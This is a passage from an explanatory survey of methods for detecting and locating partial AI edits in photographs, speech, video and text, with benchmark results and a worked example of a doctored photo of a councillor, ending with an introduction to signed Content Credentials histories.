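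Fine-tuning on Nano Banana edits greatly improved the results. TruFor scored 99.1, PIM 98.7, and MVSS-Net, a third forensic network, 100.0. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small general model to give a verdict and draw boxes around the altered regions, and it scored 93.1. All four did nearly as well on types of edit absent from their training data.

The networks were much worse at locating edits than at telling whether a picture had been edited. MVSS-Net separated the two groups perfectly, yet its masks had an average IoU of 35%. For 65% of the pictures that the small model classified as edited, its box covered the whole picture. The small model also detected edits that left no visible evidence almost as often as other edits. These results suggest that the networks were detecting something other than the edits.

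Nguyen and colleagues tested this by taking pictures apart. Applied to the councillor, the test has five versions:

1. The press photograph, with the folder.
2. The edited picture from Nano Banana, with the envelope and a redrawn background.
3. The edited picture with the area of the envelope restored from the press photograph. The councillor holds the folder again, but the background is still the editor's.
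4. The press photograph with only the envelope pasted in from the edited picture.
5. The press photograph with the same area pasted in from a recompressed copy of itself, as a check on whether the seam alone triggers the detector.

They made these versions for 630 edits, processed all of them identically, and measured how well each detector distinguished versions 2 to 5 from the untouched photograph. The table gives the AUC for each.

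| Detector, after training on Nano Banana edits | Whole edited picture | Edit undone | Only the edited patch | Seam only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 96.4 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 49.0 |
| MVSS-Net | 100.0 | 98.5 | 92.1 | 50.7 |
| Small model (verdict and boxes) | 88.0 | 69.9 | 63.8 | 53.2 |

All three detectors found the picture with the edit undone more easily than the picture in which only the edit came from Nano Banana. The seam does not explain this, because the detectors performed close to chance when it was the only clue. They were responding mainly to a trace that Nano Banana leaves over everything it redraws. The edited patch also carries this trace, which would explain why they could find the patch alone.

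The trace these detectors pick up is specific to one editor, Nano Banana. Nguyen and colleagues used a different editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to apply the same instructions to 390 of the photographs. TruFor's AUC fell from 94.1 on the Nano Banana versions to 41.2 on the Qwen versions, MVSS-Net's from 100.0 to 69.0 and PIM's from 93.2 to 70.3. At its normal threshold, MVSS-Net flagged 1.5% of the Qwen edits. On older edits by DALL-E 2, all the detectors scored between 47 and 56. Across 18 further editors they mostly scored close to chance, although MVSS-Net reached 84.6 on Nano Banana Pro, a later model in the same family.

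It is not clear what trace the networks detect. Nano Banana's pictures carry Google's SynthID watermark, so the networks may have learned to recognise the watermark, the marks of regeneration, or both. Training the small model on 3,000 extra pictures with the edit undone, labelled as authentic, did not raise its AUC on such pictures, which went from 69.9 to 69.1.

### Explanations and intentions

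Some newer detectors also give reasons in words. Nguyen and colleagues trained a version of their small model to write its reasons before its verdict, and its AUC dropped to 53. When they replaced one picture's reasons with another's, the verdict matched the substituted reasons every time. Erasing the region that the reasons cited flipped 77% of the "edited" verdicts on edited pictures, against 37% when they erased a random region of the same shape. The figures were similar (68% and 37%) for genuine pictures that the model had wrongly called edited. A written account of a suspicious shadow therefore doesn't corroborate the verdict, because the verdict follows from the account whether or not anybody edited the shadow.

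A version trained to write its verdict first, with extra weight on the verdict, recovered to 87.2, still below the score of the version that gave no reasons.

Nguyen and colleagues also had a model predict the purpose of an edit from seven options, including commercial use, privacy, misinformation and humour. On familiar types of edit, its prediction matched the reference label 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always answering "benign aesthetic", the most common label. On new types of edit, it matched 51.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for always giving that same answer. Among these new types, it flagged 36% of the harmful edits and 39% of the harmless ones as harmful.

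The reference labels were uncertain as well. Two AI models produced them and agreed on the main purpose for 74% of the edits. The labels describe what someone could plausibly use a picture for, not why its maker edited it, so even a perfect predictor could not show whether the person who drew the envelope meant it as a joke or a smear.

### What counts as the altered area

In the picture with the edit undone, the councillor is holding a folder, as in the press photograph, but an AI editor produced the background. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a background altered. The answer determines the correct mask for a regenerated picture, and so affects every score in this field.

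Most test sets treat the requested area as the altered part of a picture because it is easy to obtain. This is the region a user selected or the outline of the object named in the instruction. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it misrepresents what editors do. Many pixels inside the requested area barely change, while new light or a spill of colour often changes pixels outside it. A localiser that correctly finds those outside changes gets a lower score.

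Their test set, PIXAR, uses the changed pixels instead. They subtract the original from the edited picture and label as altered every pixel that differs by more than a set threshold. They trained two networks on the same edited pictures, one to find requested areas and the other to find changed pixels. The first reached an IoU of 11.8% and the second 15.0%. Some of that gain comes from the test itself, since they scored both networks against changed pixels, which only the second had been trained to find. With all their training data the IoU reached 18.1%, which is still low.

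Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DEAL-300K*, rejected simple subtraction for the opposite reason. Diffusion editors slightly alter every pixel to keep the whole picture consistent, so subtraction marks large areas where a viewer would notice no change. Instead, they trained a network to find differences in content between two pictures, corrected its masks by hand over several rounds, and then used it to label most of their 300,000 pictures. The whole process took one person about 42 hours.

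Lee and colleagues' view is closer to Shang's. They argue that a diffusion model leaves traces beyond the area the user asked to change, so training on masks of that area teaches a network to treat the AI traces outside it as authentic camera pixels. They trained their localiser only on whether each picture as a whole was real or fake.

A localiser's score can depend entirely on how the altered area is defined. Suppose an editor has regenerated the councillor's picture and changed all million pixels at least slightly. One localiser outlines the envelope perfectly, and another flags the entire picture. If the altered area is only the part that changes the picture's meaning, the first scores an IoU of 1.0 and the second 0.02. If it is every changed pixel, the scores swap.

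Shang and colleagues do not apply their own definition strictly, which suggests that changed pixels alone are not enough to identify the altered part of a picture. Their threshold ignores slight changes. They also discarded pictures in which too little of the requested area had changed, as when a black oven replaced a similar one, and pictures in which the changed pixels were scattered across the background. Discarding the first group relies on knowing which area the editor was supposed to change, and discarding the second favours changes that form a compact, object-like patch.

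The right definition depends on the question. To find out whether the councillor held money, a reader needs to know where the picture's meaning changed. Someone trying to read a number plate behind the councillor needs to know which pixels changed, because a regenerated plate is the model's drawing of a plate, even if nobody asked it to change one. A forensic report should therefore state which definition its mask uses.

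### What a localiser's output can prove

A localiser is most useful for a spliced edit in a good-quality file. If CAT-Net flags a tight, envelope-shaped region in the councillor's hand, and the rest of the picture has a consistent compression history, that is fair evidence that the region came from somewhere else. It does not show what the councillor was holding before, or whether the edit was material. Retouching a scratch on the folder could produce a similar mask.

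A blank mask is very weak evidence that a picture is authentic. Regenerating the picture or enlarging it with AI can produce one, and so can using an editor the localiser wasn't trained on. To rely on a blank mask, an expert would have to show that the localiser finds the suspected kind of edit in files with similar compression, which is hard when nobody knows which editor to suspect.

When edits are rare, even a good detector's verdicts on whole pictures can flag more genuine pictures than edited ones. At its normal threshold, the fine-tuned TruFor caught 93.8% of the Nano Banana edits in the main test and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the genuine pictures. If a newsroom ran it on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 were Nano Banana edits, it would catch about 94 of the edits and also flag about 356 genuine pictures, so only about one flagged picture in five would be an edit. That share would be higher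 if the newsroom checked only pictures it already had reason to doubt, and lower if the forgers used other editors.

The hardest case is a genuine picture that has passed through an AI editor. Suppose the press photographer uses one to reduce the grain, and the model redraws the picture without changing anything a viewer would notice. A detector that has learned that editor's trace could well flag the file, as it flagged the pictures with the edit undone. Mareen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI detectors flagged genuine pictures after a generative model had reprocessed them without changing their content. Such a result would correctly show that AI software had processed the picture, but it would wrongly suggest that the councillor had not held a folder.

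A mask can at least direct an investigator to the councillor's hand. To establish what was in the hand, the investigator needs something from outside the file, such as the camera original, another photographer's picture of the same moment, or a trustworthy record from the editing tool of the region it changed.

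## Finding inserted speech and altered seconds of video

*Temporal localisation* means finding which stretches of a recording someone altered. For sound, the result is a list of times, such as "31.0 to 32.5 seconds", which serves the same purpose as a mask. In *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech*, Luong, Rimon and colleagues (2025) divide the audio into short frames of equal length and label a frame 1 if any part of it is fake and 0 if not. A localiser has to predict these labels from the sound alone.

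Suppose a property developer records a 60-second phone call with a councillor, who says "I did not agree to that." Someone later uses a speech editor to replace the 1.5 seconds containing "did not agree" with a copy of the councillor's voice saying "did agree". The edit covers 2.5% of the call and reverses the councillor's answer.

### Why one score for the whole call can miss the edit

Many detectors of fake speech give a single score for a whole file. A one-minute call that includes 1.5 seconds of synthetic speech has 3,000 frames of 20 milliseconds, of which 75 are synthetic. If a good detector scores genuine frames 0.1 on average and synthetic frames 0.9, an untouched call averages 0.10 and the edited call averages (2,925 × 0.1 + 75 × 0.9) ÷ 3,000, or 0.12. A bad phone line could easily shift the score of a genuine call by more than this 0.02 difference.

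Using the highest frame score instead of the average gives the edited call a score of 0.9, but it also causes more false alarms, because any one of the 3,000 frames in an untouched call can trigger one. If one genuine frame in 1,000 scored high by accident, independently of the others, about 95% of untouched calls would contain at least one such frame.

Detectors can learn a better way to combine the frames, but only from suitable examples. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) reports that detectors trained on fully synthetic speech became substantially less reliable on partly synthetic speech, while those trained on partly synthetic speech worked on both kinds. For localisation, Luong and colleagues found that adding more genuine or fully synthetic clips to the training data often made the results worse, but adding partly synthetic clips improved them.

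### How a detector finds the seconds

A segment-level detector cuts the recording into frames, usually 20 milliseconds apart. A large speech model such as WavLM or XLS-R, which has learned the patterns of speech from many hours of recordings, converts each frame into a list of about a thousand numbers. These *speech features* describe the sound in the frame and its surroundings. A smaller network scores each list for signs of AI-made speech, and the software joins neighbouring high-scoring frames into a time range. A run of 75 high-scoring frames in the councillor's call would not be an accident, though a single one might be.

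Many detectors also look for boundaries. Pasted-in speech often differs from its surroundings in background noise, echo or pitch, so these features change abruptly at each join. A detector can find the two joins first and then judge what lies between them.

Frames limit the precision of this method, because an altered word seldom starts exactly where a frame does. In *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the start and end times of altered stretches directly. On a standard test set, the predicted times were off by less than 10 milliseconds on average. The network found about 94% of the altered stretches this way, compared with 79% when they used its frame scores.

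*Word-Anchored Temporal Forgery Localization* (2026) proposes classifying each spoken word as real or fake instead of searching for boundaries. In the councillor's call, this would test "did" and "agree" separately. The method looks less suited to a recording from which someone has cut the word "not", since the missing word leaves nothing to classify.

### Equal error rate and average precision

As with pictures, the user has to choose a threshold, and a lower one misses fewer synthetic frames but flags more genuine ones. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic frames missed equals the share of genuine frames flagged. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

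Only 75 of the 3,000 frames in the councillor's call are synthetic, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections, as they did with the newsroom's pictures. A detector with an equal error rate of 4% would find 72 of the synthetic frames but also flag 117 of the 2,925 genuine ones.

The EER also depends on a threshold that researchers can find only because they know the correct labels. Luong and colleagues tested CFPRF, an open-source detector trained on a collection called PartialSpoof. Its EER was 7.6% on new PartialSpoof clips (at a threshold of 0.09), 43.3% on LlamaPartialSpoof, a newer English collection (0.88), and 27.6% on Half-Truth, a Chinese one (0.97). At a fixed threshold of 0.5, CFPRF found 99% of the fake frames in Half-Truth, but only a quarter of the frames it flagged were fake. An investigator with a single disputed call cannot tune the threshold.

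Researchers who work on video usually score whole stretches of time, using the same overlap measure as for pictures, IoU. If the true edit runs from 31.0 to 32.5 seconds and the detector gives 31.3 to 32.8, the two share 1.2 seconds and together cover 1.8, so the IoU is 0.67. That counts as a hit if the required IoU is 0.5, but as a miss if it is 0.75.

*Average precision* at a given overlap (written AP@0.5, for example) combines the hits across a test set into one score. The software sorts all the predicted stretches from most to least confident. At each hit, it calculates the share of predictions so far that were hits. Average precision is the mean of these shares, with a zero for every altered stretch the detector never found. Under the strictest common version, AP@0.95, a prediction of the right length for the councillor's 1.5 seconds counts as a hit only if it is no more than 38 milliseconds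 early or late.

### From swapped segments to neural speech editors

Much of this research began with the PartialSpoof collection. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022) describes pairing a genuine and a synthetic version of each sentence and randomly swapping short segments between them, which produced about 109,000 partly synthetic clips. However, random swaps may not change what a speaker says, and each swap leaves a join.

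Newer speech editors generate the replacement from the words on either side, so that it fits the speaker's voice and rhythm. *PartialEdit* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used four of them: VoiceCraft, SSR-Speech, Audiobox-Speech and Audiobox. A language model changed one or occasionally two words in each sentence spoken by 108 people, and each editor produced 43,358 altered clips. A detector trained on PartialSpoof had an equal error rate of 2.55% when judging whole PartialSpoof clips and 23.72% on PartialEdit clips.

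These editors raise the same problem as full regeneration does in pictures. They compress the whole recording into a code and rebuild the sound from it, so even the unedited words change slightly. For their main collection, Zhang and colleagues cut out only the new words and pasted them into the original recording, but they also kept the rebuilt versions. A detector trained on rebuilt clips identified such clips as fake almost perfectly (an EER of 0.13%). But when they trained a localiser on pasted clips and tested it on rebuilt ones, its EER for frames was 47%, close to guessing. Training on rebuilt clips, with rebuilt genuine speech labelled as genuine, lowered this frame EER to 5.3%.

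They also tested localisers on editors absent from the training data. The table gives the EER for 20-millisecond frames, in per cent.

| Editor used for training | VoiceCraft | SSR-Speech | Audiobox-Speech | Audiobox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | 3.80 | 3.61 | 6.79 | 7.75 |
| Audiobox | 16.32 | 15.32 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| All four | 4.07 | 3.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

A localiser trained on Audiobox works on the related Audiobox-Speech but does badly on the other two. VoiceCraft's apparent difficulty may be partly due to labelling mistakes, though. Xiao and colleagues compared the VoiceCraft clips with their source recordings and found that the labelled start of the edit was right in 92% of the files they checked, but the labelled end was right in only 37%. Training on corrected labels reduced the EER of two detectors from over 7% to about 1% or less.

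Better-designed detectors are still weak on unfamiliar material. Xiao and colleagues trained their network on PartialSpoof and tested it on LlamaPartialSpoof alongside two older detectors. The network did better than both, but every equal error rate (EER) was between 24% and 45%. Further training on clips from LlamaPartialSpoof reduced the network's error rate to between 1% and 3%.

Background noise could matter just as much for a phone call. Huang, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Undetectable*, trained a detector on clips with pasted-in speech. It found the altered frames with an F1 of 97% in clean sound and 95% after MP3 compression. F1 fell to 59% with background noise quieter than the speech, and to 34% with noise louder than the speech. Even in clean sound, the detector scored only 52% on edits that an infilling model had made to match the surrounding audio. Seventeen listeners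 also found those edits harder to notice than pasted ones.

The forger in the councillor's case could delete "not" instead of synthesising "did agree". Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, sorted PartialEdit's clips by the kind of change and found deletions the hardest to locate. On clips edited with VoiceCraft, their better localiser had an F1 of 99% for substituted words and 96% for deleted ones. On clips edited with SSR-Speech, the scores were 94% and 79%. They do not know why the two editors differ so much, but suggest that the length of the edit or the smoothness of the join may play a part.

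In *Partially Edited Audio*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect that as traces of editing become fainter, verification will depend increasingly on information that the editing tool itself adds, such as a watermark in the altered sound.

### Why video is harder

If the councillor's answer were on video at 25 frames per second, the minute would contain 1,500 frames, and the altered words would cover about 38 of them. A lip-sync tool would redraw the mouth in those frames to match the new words. If the mouth filled 2% of each frame, the tool would change about 0.05% of the pixels in the video. If the camera was on the developer while the councillor spoke, the tool would not need to change any pixels. A video can also have genuine sound over altered pictures.

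The AV-Deepfake1M series covers all of these combinations. The first version, from 2023, had more than a million clips, which ran to 1,886 hours and showed 2,068 people, according to *1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge* (2024). *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 2,051,154 clips of 7,109 people. A language model chose words to insert, replace or delete to reverse a speaker's meaning, and other models produced the voice and lip movements. The researchers then added damage typical of online videos, such as blur, recompression and dropped frames. The test clips had different people, original footage and generating methods from the training clips.

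A public competition used this collection in 2025. The best team at judging whole clips reached an AUC of 97.8. The winner in localisation, Pindrop Labs, scored 77.9 at AP@0.5, 66.5 at AP@0.75 and 34.3 at AP@0.95, so it often found the right moment but not its exact start and end. BA-TFD+, an older method that had scored 96.3 at AP@0.5 on an earlier collection, scored 14.0 on this one.

Comparing lip movements with the sound can expose new speech over unaltered lips, but a good lip-sync removes the mismatch. Researchers disagree about how closely detectors should combine sound and picture. *MG-RWKV* (2026) argues that the most reliable traces in AV-Deepfake1M are in the relationship between the two, because editors alter both at once. However, *AV-Deepfake1M* (2023) also describes videos in which only one was altered, so this reasoning does not cover every clip.

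In *AV-FABLE*, Huang, Au and colleagues (2026) made 16,650 altered videos, each paired with an unaltered version, and recorded separate timelines for changes to the sound and the picture. The videos typically last about a minute and a half, and the median share of altered time is 9.45%. In 561 of them, the sound and the picture were both altered, but at entirely different moments.

Separate timelines for sound and picture reveal errors that a single timeline hides. When the researchers merged the two, their model's picture results alone scored 64 out of 100, even though they missed every altered sound. Sharing information between the sound and picture streams could also cause false alarms. On videos in which only the speech was new, a version of the model that combined the streams flagged the picture in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 5% for the unaltered counterparts. The version with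 separate streams flagged the picture in 3% of both groups.

Their full model had an average precision of 91.3 on familiar generators and 49.1 on unfamiliar ones, averaged over both streams and over fairly lenient overlap thresholds of 0.3 to 0.7. Two general AI models from the Qwen family, which accept sound and video, were asked directly to tell altered videos from untouched ones and scored an AUC of 51 to 52, barely better than guessing.

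### How well people notice partial edits

In *FakeParts* (Brison, Daiboo and colleagues, 2025), 80 people each judged 20 short clips as real or fake. They called 77% of the fully generated clips fake, 70% of the partly altered ones and 24% of the genuine ones. The abstract reports a drop of more than 30% for partial edits, but the gap in these figures is about seven percentage points.

The type of edit made a larger difference. Participants spotted 98% of clips with a changed visual style, such as an animal in a new colour, but only 61% of face swaps and 59% of clips from which a model had removed an object. DeMamba, a detector designed for fully generated video, did much worse than the participants. It gave fully generated clips an average fake score of 0.38 and partly altered clips 0.17, slightly below the 0.19 it gave genuine ones. The study did not test replaced speech. Its participants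 also knew they were looking for fakes, unlike most people who receive a forwarded clip.

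## Measuring how much of a text an AI edited

Detection software has less evidence to use in text than in pictures or sound. An envelope pasted into a photo of a street has different noise from the area around it, but a word has the same letters whether a person or an AI wrote it. The software can only examine which words appear and in what order.

Suppose a council receives two 1,000-word reports on a proposed bypass. One author writes the *polished report* alone, then has a language model improve the style throughout. The model changes about 600 words but none of the facts. Another author asks a model to strengthen the section on public opinion in the *survey report*. The model adds one 12-word sentence about a survey that never took place, "A 2024 survey found that 83% of local residents support the scheme", and leaves the other 988 words unchanged.

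People who ask how much of a text is AI may want to know whether anyone used AI at all, which words it changed, or how heavily it changed them. AI was used on both reports, and it changed 600 words in the polished report and 12 in the survey report. It edited the 600 lightly, mostly swapping one phrase for a similar one, but the 12 have no counterpart in the author's draft.

### Why "human" or "AI" misfires on polished prose

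Most detectors classify whole texts as human or AI. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested twelve of them on human writing that a model had polished. They had five models edit 300 texts from before language models came into wide use, either to a named degree, from "extremely minor" to "major", or by a set share of the words, from 1% to 75%. They discarded results that strayed too far from the original meaning, keeping about 14,700 polished texts. In one blog post, GPT-4o's "extremely minor" polish mostly adjusted commas and capital letters and changed "3:00am" to "3:00 AM".

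Such changes often triggered detectors. GLTR, which measures how predictable each word is, flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts but 40.9% of those with extremely minor edits by GPT-4o. The commercial detectors ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of texts with extremely minor edits by Llama 2, an older model.

A flag also did not show how much the AI had done. One detector flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polish and 52.0% of those with major polish. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 10.1% of texts when the model had to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it had to change 75%. The choice of model mattered more. On average, the detectors flagged 45% of texts with extremely minor edits by Llama 2, compared with 25% to 32% for the newer models, so two students who asked different models for the same light edit could get different results. The detectors date from early 2025 or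 before, but the problem also affects other detectors and other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports a significant loss of accuracy on lightly polished Arabic articles.

AI editing and AI generation change a text's style in different ways, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026). The paper measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and generated English texts and 273,420 edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text, and its words were more evenly spread (higher *entropy*). Editing barely changed the variety and slightly lowered the entropy. It mainly reduced the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words like "the" and "of". A simple classifier using the 14 features told generated from human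 text with an AUC of 97, and edited from human text with an AUC of 80.

People also disagree about what "AI text" means. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write more than 350 texts in an editor that logged every change, instruction and model reply. The logs let them label each word as human, AI or mixed, where "mixed" covers human wording that an AI corrected. Under a common rule, a text is AI if its share of AI words reaches some threshold. In the polished report, the 600 words are arguably all mixed. If mixed words don't count as AI, the share is 0% and the report is human. If they do, the share is 60% and the report is AI at a threshold of one half. Dycke and colleagues found that detectors often worked well under one definition but not under others.

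Non-native writers may be at particular risk. The title of a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), states its finding: *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. A plausible reason is that detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language may rely more on common words. They also have more reason than most to ask a model to polish their prose.

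### Adding a middle class

The simplest remedy is to train a classifier with a third class, "mixed" or "AI-edited", between human and AI. GPTZero now reports a probability for each of the three. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPTZero classified 74.7% of texts correctly, but its F1 score for the edited class was only 50.9%. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes a competing detector, though Pangram's product did worse on the edited class (43.2%).

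A middle class between human-written and AI-written text gives a corrected comma and a complete rewrite the same label. It also groups a person's draft that a model polished with a model's draft that someone altered to seem human. *Beyond the Final Actor*, by Li, Sheng and colleagues, uses four classes to separate who created a text from who edited it, because rules may treat those two kinds of draft differently.

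### EditLens: one score for the whole text

EditLens replaces the classes with a score from 0, for human text, to 1, for text that AI wrote or completely rewrote. Thai and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They collected human reviews, stories, news and educational articles from before 2022.
2. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts, using a collection of 303 instructions such as "Make this more formal", and also write new texts to match them.
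3. They measured how far each edited text had moved from its original. One measure compares the overall meaning of the two texts as numbers. The other, *soft n-grams*, counts the phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original.
4. They trained a language model to predict this distance from the edited text alone, since whoever checks a document rarely has the first draft.

In step 3, distances below a lower cutoff count as 0 and those above an upper cutoff count as 1. For the meaning measure the cutoffs are 0.03 and 0.15, so a distance of 0.06 becomes (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.15 − 0.03), or 0.25. As a check, three people experienced with AI writing picked the more heavily edited text in each of 100 pairs. Their choices agreed moderately with the two measures.

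EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated by applying two cutoffs to its score, with an average F1 of 90.4%. The F1 fell to 86.6% on emails and 85.0% on text by Llama 3.3, neither of which was in its training data. Its scores also rose with the amount of AI polishing in Saha and Feizi's texts, while Pangram's mostly stayed near 0 or 1. When Thai and colleagues edited texts with AI five times in a row, the average EditLens score rose each time.

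Shan and colleagues tested a smaller version of EditLens on their own texts. It separated AI-edited from human writing with an AUC of 97, but AI-edited from AI-generated writing with an AUC of only 85. The test was not fully independent, because they took their editing instructions from the EditLens collection.

The score doesn't depend on why a text was edited. One training instruction is "Make this read like it was written by a native speaker", and a writer who asks for that will probably get a higher score, even though the ideas and evidence are the writer's own. A public demo of *EditLens* also works best on 50 words or more, so a suspicious reader can't usefully test the survey sentence by itself.

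EditLens is also likely to miss the sentence when given the whole report. Suppose soft n-grams compares five-word phrases. A 1,000-word report contains 996 of them, and only 16 overlap the new sentence, so at most 1.6% lack a match. The lower cutoff for this measure is 6%, so a survey report in the training data would have had a target score of 0, the same as a purely human text. Deletions affect the measure even less, because every phrase that remains still has its match, so a model could remove a paragraph of caveats without changing the measure.

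### Change points: where the text shifts

In *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a document as a sequence and look for the places where authorship switches, much as a statistician might look for the day a factory's output changed.

A detector first scores each sentence. Fast-DetectGPT's score, for example, measures how much more probable the actual words are than the alternatives a language model would typically generate there, and it tends to be higher for AI text. The software then tries splitting the text at every sentence boundary. For each split, it takes the difference between the average scores before and after and multiplies it by √(n₁n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences on each side. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the software marks that split as a change point and searches each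 side again. Finally, it sorts the segments into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group AI.

Suppose six human sentences with an average score of 0.2 come before four AI sentences with an average score of 0.8. Splitting after the sixth sentence gives √(24 ÷ 10) × 0.6, or 0.93. Splitting one sentence too early gives 0.76 and one too late gives 0.75, so the true boundary gives the highest value. An improved version gives more weight to longer sentences, whose scores are more reliable.

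The training signal comes entirely from the underlying detector, so the splitting needs no labelled examples. Li and colleagues tested the method on 300 human documents after an AI had rewritten or continued part of each. They measured errors with *WindowDiff*, which slides a window along the text and averages the difference between the predicted and true number of boundaries inside it. A perfect score is 0. The method scored 0.19 on encyclopaedia-style answers, 0.10 on news and 0.28 on stories, while asking a language model directly which sentences were AI-written gave 0.49 to 0.60. On real texts that people had written with the older model GPT-3, the method's error rose to 0.36.

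The method has little evidence for detecting a single inserted sentence. With one sentence on one side of the split, the multiplier is always below 1, compared with 1.55 for the four and six sentences above, so that sentence's score must stand out on its own. Short sentences also have the least reliable scores. Li and colleagues found an error of 0.38 for insertions of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), the shortest they tested, and 0.22 for insertions of 100 tokens.

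The method also assumes that each segment was written entirely by a human or entirely by an AI. A report polished by AI has the same mixture throughout, so there may be no change to find. In that case, the software runs the ordinary detector on the whole document, and the problem Saha and Feizi described applies again.

### MixDetect: word by word

*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates for each word whether AI changed it and how heavily. Its training labels come from aligning the human originals in the EditLens collection with their edited versions. The software matches identical stretches, then pairs words between them that play similar roles in context, keeping them in order. Unchanged words are labelled 0. Replaced words are labelled as edited, with an intensity that depends on how different they are from the originals, and inserted words get the maximum intensity of 1.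 A small language model learns to predict both values from the edited text alone.

Averaging over the words gives the *scope*, the share of words that AI edited, and the *intensity*, the average size of those edits. Multiplying the two gives an overall magnitude. Stronger instructions to polish a text made other models edit steadily more words but hardly changed the intensity.

On the EditLens test texts, MixDetect distinguished edited from unedited words with an AUC of 88.5. Bao and colleagues used a version also trained on generated text to sort whole texts into three classes. The table compares its average F1, in per cent, with that of two sizes of EditLens. The figures for the large one come from Thai and colleagues.

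| Detector | Familiar kinds of text | Emails | Unseen Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixDetect | 91.6 | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| EditLens, small | 88.1 | 67.4 | 86.0 |
| EditLens, large | 90.4 | 86.6 | 85.0 |

Bao and colleagues compared MixDetect only with the small version, which makes MixDetect's lead look bigger than it is. Its real advantage is that it can point to particular words. It also distinguished AI editing from ordinary revision. In 86 sets of student essays, the average magnitude was 0.0109 for both the first drafts and the students' own revisions, and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions.

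Deleted words get no label, so MixDetect cannot flag a "not" that a model removed. Bao and colleagues also warn that results may vary with language and writing style, and that nobody should decide a misconduct case on MixDetect's output alone.

### Extent and harm

Suppose MixDetect measured both bypass reports perfectly, and the edits in the polished report had an average intensity of 0.5.

| | Polished report | Survey report |
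|---|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | 60% | 1.2% |
| Average intensity | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Overall magnitude | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| False statements added | 0 | 1 |

The harmless report scores 25 times as high as the misleading one. The invented survey adds only 0.012 to the score, about what the students' essays scored without AI. A council that screened reports by overall score would therefore question the wrong author.

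Better measurement would not solve this, because the score depends only on how the text was produced. If the author had typed the invented figure without AI, it would mislead councillors just as much, but a perfect detector would score the report 0.

Sometimes it matters how a text was made. A teacher who allows proofreading but not ghostwriting wants to know how much of the work the student did, and the polished report might break the teacher's rules although everything in it is true. For the council, a word-level map could still help by drawing attention to the 12 words. An otherwise human report should have few other high scores, so a run of 12 would stand out, though Bao and colleagues did not test single inserted sentences. An editor who looks up every cited survey would also catch the false figure, whoever wrote it. But enforcing a publisher's rules about disclosing AI use requires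 a separate check of how the text was made.

### Pictures of documents

Altered receipts and invoices are an extreme case of the same gap, because changing one digit can change the whole claim. If someone photographs an invoice and uses an AI editor to turn £1,200 into £7,200, a text detector can't detect the change, because a number has no writing style. The digit might cover 600 of the image's million pixels, or 0.06%. Even if a localiser found all of them, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest would add about 1,000 pixels and reduce the IoU to 0.38. As with other photographs, a localiser would probably miss the digit if the AI editor had redrawn the whole picture. Checking whether the items add up to the total needs no forensic software, but a careful forger will change the items too. Comparing the invoice with the supplier's own copy would show whether it had been altered.

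## Signed edit histories: what Content Credentials record

The best check on an altered invoice is the supplier's own copy, but someone who sees the councillor's picture on social media has no original to compare it with. Content Credentials give that person a signed history of the file to consult, which each supporting tool extends when it makes a change. C2PA published version 2.3 of the technical specification in January 2026, and its July 2026 paper on synthetic content explains how to record AI edits under version 2.4.

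### From statements to a signature

Suppose the press photographer's camera supports Content Credentials. When it takes the picture, it also produces a *manifest*, a signed entry in the file's history, in four steps:

1. The camera writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. They must include how the file came into existence, which for a new photograph is the action "created", with the source type "digital capture".
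2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it as another statement. C2PA calls this the *hard binding*, and every standard manifest contains exactly one.
3. It lists all the statements in a *claim*, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.

Each step includes a hash of the one before, so tampering is detectable. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the binding. Replacing that hash breaks the match between the binding and the claim. Rewriting the claim invalidates the signature, and nobody can sign the new claim in the camera's name without the camera's key.

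A *certificate* connects the signing key to a named holder, such as a camera maker. The viewer's software looks for that certificate on a list of trusted signers, much as a web browser does for a bank's website. C2PA keeps one such list, and in late 2025 it began a conformance programme to check that products handle the records correctly.

### The councillor's record

When the AI editor opens the press photograph, it can't add anything to the camera's manifest without breaking the camera's signature. It writes a second manifest instead and names the press photograph as an *ingredient*, an earlier file from which the present one comes. The new manifest has to start with "opened", because the editor did not create the scene from nothing. The actions that follow list what the editor did. In simplified form, the envelope picture would then contain this history:

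```
MANIFEST 1, signed by the camera
  created     source type: digital capture
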